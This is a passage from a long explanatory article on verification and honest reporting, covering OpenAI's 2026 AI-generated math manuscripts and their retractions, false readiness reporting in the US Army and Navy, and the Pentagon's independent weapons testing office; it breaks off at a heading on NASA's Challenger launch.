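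According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of the model as agents to work on the Navier-Stokes problem. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* reports that GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise the result in Lean.

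The kernel checks a formal proof the same way whoever wrote it, so it matters little that one of OpenAI's own models wrote this one. Outsiders do need to confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem. The press disagreed about how much was already settled. Quanta Magazine ran the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), while IBTimes Australia wrote that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. After the October release, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* still called it a "proposed solution".

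The delay is weak evidence against the proof, since experts often take months or years to accept a major result. If the formal statement is the right one, an error in the logic is very unlikely. (OpenAI has said that it won't claim the prize.)

The dispute over credit is harder to resolve, because a formal proof in Lean does not record where its ideas came from. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved a related problem. Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's Codex and asked whether information from those sessions had influenced OpenAI's work. OpenAI denied that any person or AI agent on the project had looked at user data, though it acknowledged that de-identified data can be used to improve its models. It also acknowledged that the pair had been first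 to solve their problem, which concerned the forced Euler equations, a different description of fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had "now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems", but didn't say which ones. The claim was ten times larger than the one OpenAI had withdrawn a year earlier, and outsiders couldn't check it until the company published the proofs in October.

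### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. (The Riemann hypothesis would put all the zeros that matter at exactly 1/2.)

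OpenAI disclosed far more this time. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, lists formal proofs of "many" results, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing costs and statistics on the problems attempted. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But it published neither the prompts nor the model's name, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

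After the first withdrawals, 300 of 719 manuscripts (about 42%) had formal proofs of their main results, according to Voss (2026) in *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error*. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

The number of problems attempted also matters. After the August release, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. In October, OpenAI said the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

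Failed attempts don't make a correct proof wrong, but they do affect how likely an unchecked proof is to be correct. Suppose the model correctly solved 335 of the 4,000 problems, and in 1% of the other cases wrote a wrong proof convincing enough to publish. About 37 of the 372 published results, or 10%, would then be wrong.

Because a wrong proof can't pass Lean, any errors must be among the results without correct formal proofs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 42% of the results have such proofs and the collection contains 37 errors. All 37 are then among the other 216 results, an error rate of 17%. Many sound proofs lack a formal version simply because writing one takes a lot of work, but a reader should still trust an unformalised manuscript less than the average manuscript in the collection.

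### How one wrong sign sank three papers

A wrong sign in a proof can be harmless, or it can invalidate the proof. If an argument needs the sum of two positive terms to be large, but the second should have been subtracted, the two may cancel and the rest of the proof no longer follows.

On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI announced that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript. Voss says the error was in a geometry proof. It also invalidated a construction that two other manuscripts used. OpenAI withdrew all three and attached a notice to each explaining "the gap". In the announcement, quoted by Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, OpenAI said it had also revised 14 other manuscripts with "proof repairs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies" and one updated citation.

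Lean would have rejected the first paper's proof at the faulty step. It could have accepted the other two only with a proof that the construction worked or an explicit assumption that it did. So none of the three papers can have had a complete formal proof of its claim.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised to see an error spread in this way and suspected that people would find more. The release has almost two manuscripts per family, and an error in one can invalidate another that builds on it. If each paper has a 5% chance of a fatal error of its own, a paper that depends on another has nearly a 10% chance of failing.

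Reports differ on who caught the errors. Fakti.bg writes that OpenAI said it had discovered them in an internal audit, whereas Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Both may be right, since 17 manuscripts were changed and more than one reader may have found errors in them. But if an internal audit could find a fatal error within a day of publication, OpenAI could have run one before publishing.

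### What outside mathematicians made of the results

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the majority that had not been formalised. He also asked OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model had failed, since a total alone doesn't show what kinds of problem it can't solve.

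Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich, a professor at Rutgers University, wrote that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for the zeta function result. He was describing how important the result would be, not reporting that he had checked the proof. At the time of the release, IBTimes Australia wrote that the mathematical community had not confirmed the major claims.

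Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought that the citations, at least, had improved.

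Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anybody at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, "open problem" again needs a careful definition. A question that a model has just posed is unanswered, but nobody has tried and failed to answer it, so answering it is weaker evidence of the model's ability.

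### Better reviewed or only easier to check?

The 2026 release was easier to check. In 2025 Bloom could correct OpenAI quickly because he happened to run the list its staff had misread. In 2026 anyone could download the manuscripts, run the formal proofs and compare corrected versions with the originals, which OpenAI promised to keep public.

A computer had checked the logic of about 300 manuscripts more strictly than most journal referees would. OpenAI left much of the reviewing of the other 419 to its readers. The model needed a few hours of computing per result, but if a specialist needs a week to review each manuscript, reviewing all 419 would take one person about eight years.

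OpenAI did consult an independent group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group said that the collection contained solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but it has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia. Nor could it stop the release. Its first public advice was that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all, according to a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics that The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* describes. The advice came on 29 September, after OpenAI had already claimed more than 100 solutions, so it was partly too late. The association accused OpenAI of disregarding it and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. (Its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so it would probably have objected to a perfectly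 checked release as well.)

Townsend proposed more modestly that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with formal proofs first. OpenAI could have posted the others separately as drafts, without counting them among its results, so that people could still repair or extend any useful ideas in them. The number in the headlines would then have been about 300 instead of 722.

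## Readiness reports in the US Army and Navy

A ship or battalion that was ready in January may not be ready in June, because people leave, engines wear out and skills fade. The US armed forces therefore ask commanders to report readiness repeatedly. Much of this reporting depends on what officers say, and their careers may suffer if the news is bad.

### How a unit gets its rating

The services rate a unit from 1 (ready for its full wartime mission) to 4 (in need of more resources or training first) in four areas: personnel, equipment on hand, working equipment and training. The worst of the four ratings becomes the overall rating, so a battalion with a 3 for training and a 1 for everything else is rated 3 overall. Its commander may raise the overall rating to a 2, or lower it to a 4, by explaining why in writing, but cannot change the ratings for the four areas. This discretion makes sense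 because a headcount doesn't show which soldiers are missing, and a battalion that lacks 5% of its soldiers is much less ready if those soldiers are all mechanics.

However, a commander can get a better rating without this discretion, because the unit itself supplies most of the figures. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) quotes a captain who reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were working, while knowing that they would all break down if anyone ordered them to move the next day. The captain thought this didn't matter because the number only filled a box on a slide.

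### 297 days of training in 256 days

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired Army officers on the Army War College staff, wanted to know what officers do when headquarters order more than anyone can carry out. They talked with some civilians and scores of officers, including captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

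In 2002 Wong added up all the training that higher headquarters required of a company. It came to 297 days, but company commanders had only 256 days available. A company that spent all 256 days on required training, leaving none for training its own commander thought useful, would have completed only 86% of the requirement. In 2012 the Army's inspector general looked at companies preparing for deployment at 16 locations and found none where the companies could complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks.

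Units can't do everything required of them, and according to Wong and Gerras they can rarely report that they haven't, so some of their reports must be false. Many of the officers they spoke to at first insisted that they had never given a false report, and it usually took about 20 minutes before they hinted otherwise.

One captain said a nine-man squad had too few computers for an online course, so it had its smartest member take the course nine times and print a certificate for each man. Another captain, in a combat zone, had to hold quarterly training on preventing sexual assault. Headquarters told the platoons to gather round the radio, gave them a single instruction ("Don't touch girls") and reported the training as done.

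A third captain falsified a medical report. A bomb had injured a platoon leader and the lieutenant who was about to replace him, and both needed an assessment for brain injury. The captain changed the distance at which one of them had been standing, so that nobody would order his evacuation and leave the platoon without a leader. The motive was decent, but the rule had a real purpose, which was to catch brain injuries.

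Commanders also gave optimistic ratings to forces other than their own. Several officers said that assessments described partner forces as unready when an American unit arrived and as improved by the time it left. One colonel said, "Everyone wanted to believe what they wanted to believe."

### Ethical numbness

Wong and Gerras argue that officers who repeatedly sign for things that didn't happen become ethically numb. An officer may feel uneasy the first time she confirms a counselling session that never took place, but after many such signatures she treats the form as routine paperwork and no longer sees a moral choice. The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick had earlier called this process "ethical fading".

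The officers' vocabulary made dishonest reporting easier. They spoke of "fudging", "massaging" and "checking the box", and of "pencil-whipping" a requirement, which means signing it off without doing the work. Some called it prioritising, or accepting prudent risk. Psychological distance, which grows with the number of steps between an officer and the dishonest act, also made it easier. Most of these officers would have hated to tell a superior face to face that their unit had finished a course it hadn't taken, but they had little trouble ticking a box on a checklist.

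Their superiors were seldom fooled. "Nobody believes the data," one Pentagon staff officer said, and others admitted they had sent up the same sort of data when they served in units. The lies could still do harm, because a reader who discounts every report also discounts the honest ones, and a commander who truthfully reports 85% looks worse than colleagues who claim 100%. Officers also disagreed about which lies were trivial. Some thought it was fine to keep quiet when a soldier fired a weapon by accident, while others considered this a serious breach of duty.

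The monograph makes three recommendations. First, senior officers should admit that they, too, have lived with this culture. Many lectured about it readily but were reluctant to discuss their own experience of it. Second, a central authority should review all the requirements and reduce their number, and the Army should check minor matters by sampling or audit instead of requiring an officer's signature. Third, leaders should aim for full compliance but accept a report of 85%. This last proposal would be difficult for senior leaders, because they would have to tell a politician or an interest group that its favourite course was no longer compulsory.

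### What the discussions can establish

Wong and Gerras don't say exactly how many people they spoke to or how they chose them, so their study can't be used to estimate what share of officers lie or what share of reports are false. They nevertheless write that most Army officers routinely lie, a stronger claim than a set of conversations can support. Officers may also hide what they did from colleagues during a discussion, or exaggerate it once somebody else has confessed. The researchers pressed for specifics when officers were vague, and the vivid answers are the ones that get published.

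The central claim has support beyond the anecdotes, since the count of training days and the inspector general's visits also show that full compliance was impossible. As early as 1970, during the Vietnam War, an Army War College study called inaccurate reporting "rampant".

### The destroyers based in Japan

On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship, killing seven of its crew. Two months later another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Both ships were based in Yokosuka, Japan.

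The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in May 2015 that cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had no planned training periods. Their schedules set aside 33% of the time for maintenance and 67% for deployment. Schedules for ships based in the United States set aside 26% for training. Crews in Japan trained when they could, an approach that Navy personnel called "train on the margins".

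Crews must earn and regularly renew certifications in areas such as seamanship and air warfare. In *Navy Readiness*, GAO's testimony to the Senate after the collisions, Pendleton (2017) reported that 37% of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired by June 2017, up from 7% in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications were at least five months out of date. GAO also counted ships, and found that eight of the 11 had expired certifications in areas that included seamanship (CNN, 2017).

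The Defense Department agreed with GAO in 2015 and said it had drawn up new schedules, but in August 2017 the schedules for the Japan-based cruisers and destroyers were still under review. Pendleton testified that the department had implemented only one of 14 recommendations on Navy readiness. This count is a little unfair, since GAO had made three of the recommendations just a week earlier, but it may also overstate the department's progress. The recommendation listed as implemented is one of two from May 2015. The department had not acted on the other, so the implemented one appears to be about the schedules, which the destroyers were not yet using.

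### Waivers in place of training

When a ship in Japan couldn't renew a certification, its captain had to write a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review* calls these plans training waivers, but each one was supposed to explain the risk of operating without the certification, how to reduce that risk in the meantime (for example, with extra supervision), and how the ship would recertify. Headquarters was then supposed to decide whether to send the ship to sea.

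The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) reports that nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one lapse in certification, although such lapses were supposed to be rare. Each lapse had a plan to address it. Almost all the plans for ships in Yokosuka gave lack of training time as the cause and rescheduled training as the remedy, which did not make crews any better at avoiding collisions in the meantime. The plans nevertheless made ships look continuously available, and the Seventh Fleet, which commanded them, relied on the plans when it assigned missions. No independent body checked that certification standards were being maintained.

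Unlike Army officers, these captains could report that a certification had expired, and they did, so they had no need to lie. Their superiors received accurate reports and treated them as paperwork. Permission to report 85%, as Wong and Gerras propose, therefore helps only if someone then acts on the other 15%.

Demand for the Seventh Fleet's ships was growing. Its cruisers and destroyers spent an average of 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016. The U.S. Navy found that requests for ships came from several sources and nobody consistently ranked them, so every task was a priority. Admiral Bill Moran, then the Navy's second-ranking officer, had believed for many years that the ships in Japan had the best-trained crews because they were always operating, but he later called this "the wrong assumption," according to Federal News Network.

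### Weak evidence behind valid certificates

Even an up-to-date certification could conceal problems. When assessors examined the Fitzgerald's navigation in February 2017, four months before the collision, they noted by hand in most of the exercises that the bridge communicated poorly with other parts of the ship, but they didn't mention this pattern in their summary. On the night of the collision, the team in the ship's combat information center should have been helping the bridge track other vessels but wasn't following what was happening on the bridge.

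The McCain had borrowed three sailors from the cruiser USS Antietam, and the duty list showed them as qualified. Two had received their qualifications on the day they came aboard, without a new test on the McCain. The third was working the throttles just before the collision and slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, not realising that the controls were no longer linked. This made the ship turn faster towards the tanker's path. The bridge team also believed that the steering had failed, but they had switched it to another console by mistake.

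Crews were also poor judges of their own equipment. On average, surface ship crews had recorded only 18% of the defects that the Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey found on their ships. Much of the gap may be honest error, as the Navy suspected that crews didn't know their systems well enough. Other visiting inspectors were often too lenient. Many told the review team that they didn't want to get sailors into trouble before giving them a chance to improve, so they gave their frankest criticism to fellow specialists and left it out of the reports that captains read. They also ordered parts and repaired faults themselves, which helped the crew but made it harder to certify that the crew could manage alone. More inspections might not have helped, because a ship could already face 238 inspections and assistance visits in three years.

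It is harder to say how much the expired certifications contributed to the collisions. All four Navy ships that had serious accidents in the region in 2017 had surface warfare certifications that had expired nine to 17 months earlier. But nearly every ship in Japan had some expired certification, and most of them had no serious accident. The U.S. Navy blamed the accidents first on poor seamanship and weak teamwork on the bridge. Missing training makes both more likely, but past luck had hidden the risk. Headquarters took each completed mission as proof that earlier decisions had been right.

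A second review, ordered by the Navy secretary, reached much the same conclusion. According to the U.S. Navy (2018), leaders had gradually accepted more risk and relaxed standards to meet operational and financial demands, which it called a "normalization" of risk. GAO had published the evidence two years before the collisions but had no power to keep a ship in port.

### Has reporting improved since?

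The Comprehensive Review recommended that the Navy cancel all existing waiver plans until it had examined every ship in Japan. It also recommended a permanent command to maintain, train and certify these ships, because the Seventh Fleet had been responsible for both preparing and using them. The U.S. Navy's *Surface Force Readiness Reforms* dates the new command and a council to oversee the reforms to early 2018. The command's main job was the ships' readiness, but it was still part of the Navy and lacked GAO's independence.

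The Navy measures crews by "fill", the number of people on a ship, and "fit", whether they have the right skills and experience. GAO found that these data are unreliable, partly because of how the Navy calculates skill, according to gCaptain's *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management*. Testifying for GAO in *Military Readiness*, Maurer (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that the Navy therefore did not know the full extent of its gaps in skill and experience. GAO made 11 recommendations on this in April 2024, and the Navy still had to act on them in February 2026.

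The crew figures may include sailors who are unavailable to work. Sailors who are ill or on loan to another ship remain assigned to their own ship, and officials told GAO that the Navy did not track how many were absent for these reasons. In the survey for GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024), 63% of the executive officers who responded said it was at least moderately difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors they had. The report made seven recommendations about maintenance done by sailors, and the Navy had dealt with one of them by the time of Maurer's testimony.

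The old attitude has not disappeared either. In 2025 the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship. Navy investigators named fatigue as a key factor, and crew members described a "just get it done" atmosphere.

Aircraft figures look more candid in the Army and Air Force. In 2024, 25 of their 27 types of aircraft that support military missions missed the annual target for the share of aircraft fit to fly a mission, according to Maurer. It is unlikely that anyone set out to inflate figures this poor. In fiscal year 2022, the Navy began to put less weight on this percentage and more on the number of usable aircraft. That number may well be more useful to a commander planning an operation, but GAO could no longer compare the Navy's results with an annual percentage target, which its aircraft had almost always missed.

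## The Pentagon's independent weapons test office

The US armed services also have to judge whether their new weapons work, and a service that has waited years for a weapon rarely wants to hear that it doesn't work. In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office, under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to judge weapons independently. The Senate backed it by 91 votes to 5 after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The office soon had to assess an anti-aircraft gun that the Army was already buying.

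### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York had two radar-directed 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis and was meant to protect troops near the front from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion. To save time, it scheduled less testing than usual before production and left the competing contractors largely alone during early development. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) found that the contract with the winner, Ford Aerospace, added to the pressure. The company had offered fixed prices for three yearly batches. The Army had to accept each offer by a set date, regardless of how the gun was performing, so it risked losing a good price if it waited for better test results.

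In a test that began in November 1981, the gun still had faults that Ford should have corrected. The Army ordered the first batch in May 1982 anyway. Its testers then abandoned a seven-month reliability test because the prototype was in no condition to complete it.

Congress heard little about shortfalls in weapons testing. Testifying for GAO, Connor (1984) described a durability test in which the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles, because time was short and parts kept failing. In its data sheet for Congress, the Army reported only that the number of events was less than planned, which was true but didn't show how large the shortfall was.

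### Why the gun passed one test and failed another

A developmental test measures a weapon against the specifications in its contract, under controlled conditions. In an operational test, soldiers run and maintain the weapon in conditions close to combat, against a simulated enemy. The Sergeant York went through both kinds in 1985.

It met 141 of the 163 specifications in the developmental test. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 shortfalls particularly significant. For example, the power and actuation subsystem ran for 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260.

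The operational test went much worse. Helicopters hovered beyond the gun's range and inflicted heavy losses on the troops it was protecting. The gun was available at most 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%. The Army's own test agency estimated that waiting for parts and paperwork would have reduced availability to 33%.

People write specifications years in advance, guessing what will matter in battle. A gun can meet every specification for hitting aircraft within its range and still be useless against a pilot who stays out of range. A developmental test has no opponent looking for such weaknesses, and it reveals less than an operational test about whether ordinary soldiers can keep the weapon running in bad weather and rough terrain.

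When the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York gun, Ford said it had met the Army's "contractual specification requirements", the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. The claim was mostly true, and Ford's warranty covered only the specifications. Time reported that even Congress had made further funding depend on a certificate that the gun met its contract specifications. A better-built gun could therefore have satisfied Congress and still failed to protect anyone.

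### Four verdicts on one set of trials

The Army evaluated the operational test three times, and its verdict grew more favorable each time. It had decided beforehand that the gun would count as effective if friendly losses were 27% to 36% lower than with the Vulcan, the older gun it was replacing.

The first evaluators thought that 51 half-hour trials were too few and too varied to be conclusive. They gave more weight to the gun's 1,200 or more chances to engage an aircraft, and concluded that it was ineffective. The Army's test agency then left out trials in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, which shrank the sample further. It found that the gun had met the criterion, but acknowledged the criterion's limitations. The Army secretary's office issued the official verdict on 22 August 1985, calling the gun significantly better than the Vulcan without repeating the caveat.

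The Defense Department told GAO that the three assessments were stages of one process, and that the last assessors had more and better results than the first. That may be so, but DOT&E reviewed the same data as the Army and agreed with the first evaluators. It accepted that the Sergeant York was somewhat better than the Vulcan, but found that the gun did not adequately protect the troops, as it had been bought to do. Much of the disagreement between the Army and DOT&E therefore came from the low standard the Army had set.

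Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted DOT&E's evaluation and cancelled the gun on 27 August, after Ford had delivered 64 of them (newspapers said 65). The Pentagon had already spent $1.8 billion. Weinberger expected to save another $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). The realistic trials had cost $54 million, less than 2% of the expected savings. Weeks before the cancellation, DOT&E's first director, John Krings, had written to a congressman that the limits on the live-fire part of the trials were "significant", according to another report in the Los Angeles Times (1985).

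### The dispute over the Bradley

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle carries infantry, a cannon, anti-tank missiles and a lot of ammunition into battle. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who monitored its live-fire tests for the Pentagon, wanted to know what would happen when an enemy hit a fully loaded one. He worked under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, not for DOT&E. The chief's staff ran live-fire testing at the time.

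Burton told Congress that the Army had chosen the exact spots to hit and guided its weapons to them on rails. According to Vinch (1986), in *Blasting the Bradley*, he said such tests were fine as far as they went, but that the Army should also have fired at the Bradley under simulated combat conditions. Accounts sympathetic to Burton also allege that the Army used Romanian rockets with smaller warheads than Soviet ones and filled the fuel tanks with water.

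GAO supported the main complaint. According to GAO's *Concerns About the Army's Vulnerability Testing*, the tests did not realistically show how vulnerable the Bradley was, and the Army's report omitted expected casualties. GAO also found that the Army had avoided some shots likely to cause severe damage, had not used some of the most current stand-ins for enemy weapons, and had not tested the infantry version, where casualties would be higher.

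The Army denied rigging the tests. Its fullest reply came from General Maxwell Thurman, its vice chief of staff, in testimony reproduced in *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023). He said the defense secretary's office had helped design the tests, approved the plan and, along with GAO, watched the tests. The Army had fired 68 shots at the vehicle and its components, ten of them at a fully loaded Bradley. Thurman argued that random shots yield no usable data, and that nobody needed a test to learn that certain hits would be catastrophic. An Army spokesman made a similar point to Vinch, saying, "We already know that if we fire at it randomly it will blow up."

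Some of the disagreement was about how to count casualties. For shot 38, the defense secretary's analyst counted five and the Army counted three, because the Army didn't think a ruptured eardrum put a soldier out of action. Thurman pointed out that the general sitting beside him had ruptured an eardrum in Vietnam and gone on to win a medal in the same action.

Both sides had a point about where to aim. Carefully aimed shots efficiently show which parts need protection, but measuring how often a hit destroys the vehicle requires shots spread over it as an enemy's would be. Ten such shots would give only a very rough estimate. If five of ten random shots destroyed the vehicle, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 81%. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) concluded that the Pentagon had to decide which of the two purposes mattered more before anyone could agree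 on how to choose the shots. It also found that tests on fully loaded vehicles and aircraft had produced several surprises that other methods might have missed.

The Army's argument that it already knew the Bradley would explode seems the weakest part of its case. If it knew, it had more reason to estimate the casualties. Even the Pentagon's director of testing, who defended the Army's methods, admitted that the tests should have come before production. By then the Army had more than 2,000 Bradleys in service.

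Congress ordered more tests and passed a law requiring realistic live-fire tests of new systems before they go beyond low-rate production, the small batches a factory makes while it is still setting up. The Army moved the Bradley's ammunition, and GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) also lists extra armour, liners to stop flying debris and changes to fuel storage. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* credits Burton's tests with saving American lives. POGO is an advocacy group whose predecessor had campaigned against the Bradley. The Army called the changes marginal improvements to an already good vehicle.

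### What the office can and cannot do

The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss him. The director reports directly to both the defense secretary and Congress, so the services can't soften his reports before they arrive. The services run the operational tests, but the director must approve their plans for major programmes, which makes it harder for them to choose an easy test. The office now also oversees live-fire testing.

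Before full production of a major weapon, the director must report on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A suitable weapon is one that troops can keep working in the field. DOT&E has no veto, because the defense secretary can approve production even if the report is unfavourable. Defense Secretary Weinberger stopped the Sergeant York because he believed DOT&E's evaluation over the Army's.

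The report can also come late, because the rule allows low-rate production to start without it. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted a congressional source complaining that by the time of an operational test, "we've bought half the units". By its test, the Army had ordered about a quarter of its Sergeant York guns (146 of 614), enough to make cancellation expensive.

Most of DOT&E's findings are less dramatic. By 2020 the Army was giving the Bradley a stronger suspension, electrical system and powertrain to carry the weight that earlier upgrades had added. During a test at Fort Hood in Texas, the turret batteries produced toxic fumes that entered the cabin, according to Inside Defense's *DOT&E report*. The Army delayed the gunnery trials until it had fixed the problem. DOT&E also reported, on preliminary evidence, that the upgrade had not introduced any significant new vulnerability to enemy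 fire. It planned to publish its full evaluation a few months before the Army decided whether to release the vehicles to units.

### Does independent testing cost too much time?

Programme managers have long complained that DOT&E adds cost and delay. The evidence is mixed. GAO found in 1987 that live-fire tests cost a very small share of a programme's budget. According to POGO, a later GAO report found that DOT&E had no significant dispute with 90% of the programmes it evaluated. But disputes can take a long time. The first live-fire tests of armoured vehicles started almost two years late, largely because Pentagon officials and testers couldn't agree on what the tests were for.

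The Sergeant York shows that too little testing can also cause delay. The Army expected to field the gun in six and a half years. Partly because too little was known about its performance, the gun lost its first year's production money, which set production back by about 18 months. By 1985 the Army's estimate had grown to ten years, which was still less than the average of nearly 12 years for seven comparable weapons the Army developed conventionally.

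Fast development can work when the technology is simple. The Army took a similar approach with the Multiple Launch Rocket System and had it in service in just over six years. The launcher didn't have to find or track moving targets, and its schedule left time for an operational test before full production.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days and expected to save $300 million a year.

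Counts of the original staff differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, so the order cut the total by about half. The office also had 126 authorised civilian posts, and reducing those to 30 is a cut of about three-quarters. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists civilian posts by area, and its figures for May 2025 total only 89.

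| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026, the cyber team had almost recovered, but the team for land weapons such as the Bradley still had barely a quarter of its posts.

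DOT&E's list of programmes to oversee fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, having stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Part of the drop came from programmes finishing testing, merging or ending, rather than from the cuts. But the remaining staff told GAO that they were covering more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know. For about two months, they also lost access to test data that a contractor had managed for them. GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. It did not identify a weapon that had done so, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (2026).

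In November 2025 Hegseth defended a wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops do face a risk while they wait years for a better weapon, but a weapon that arrives early and doesn't work also creates operational risk. An independent test is one of the few ways to find such a failure before combat.

Fast-track programmes were already getting little independent scrutiny. By February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on one fast-track route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more. DOT&E staff warned that the military services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. AI-enabled weapons developed as rapid prototypes could escape DOT&E's scrutiny in the same way.

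In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress responded by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. GAO asked whether Congress should also make oversight of fast-track and classified programmes compulsory. The Pentagon has nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, a summary of an article in Responsible Statecraft.

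By the end of July 2026 DOT&E had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is a reasonable worry about future reports. But the old ones had been public for years and any serious adversary probably has copies, so American taxpayers and journalists are the most likely to lose access.

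Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August, asking him to reverse the cuts and restore the reports. They argued that Congress had always intended the public to see an unclassified version, though the clause they quoted requires only that the director send such a version to Congress. They asked 26 questions, including one about using AI to do some of DOT&E's work, but none about how the smaller office will test weapons that depend on AI.

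## Safety engineering at NASA and in the US submarine force

The Pentagon's test office can advise against buying a weapon, but it cannot stop the purchase. A technical authority has more power, because it alone may grant exceptions to technical requirements. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) urged NASA to create one. It cited the US submarine force as a model, because engineers there already had this power. By then NASA had lost two shuttles and 14 astronauts, and engineers had raised concerns before each loss.

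### The night before Challenger's launch

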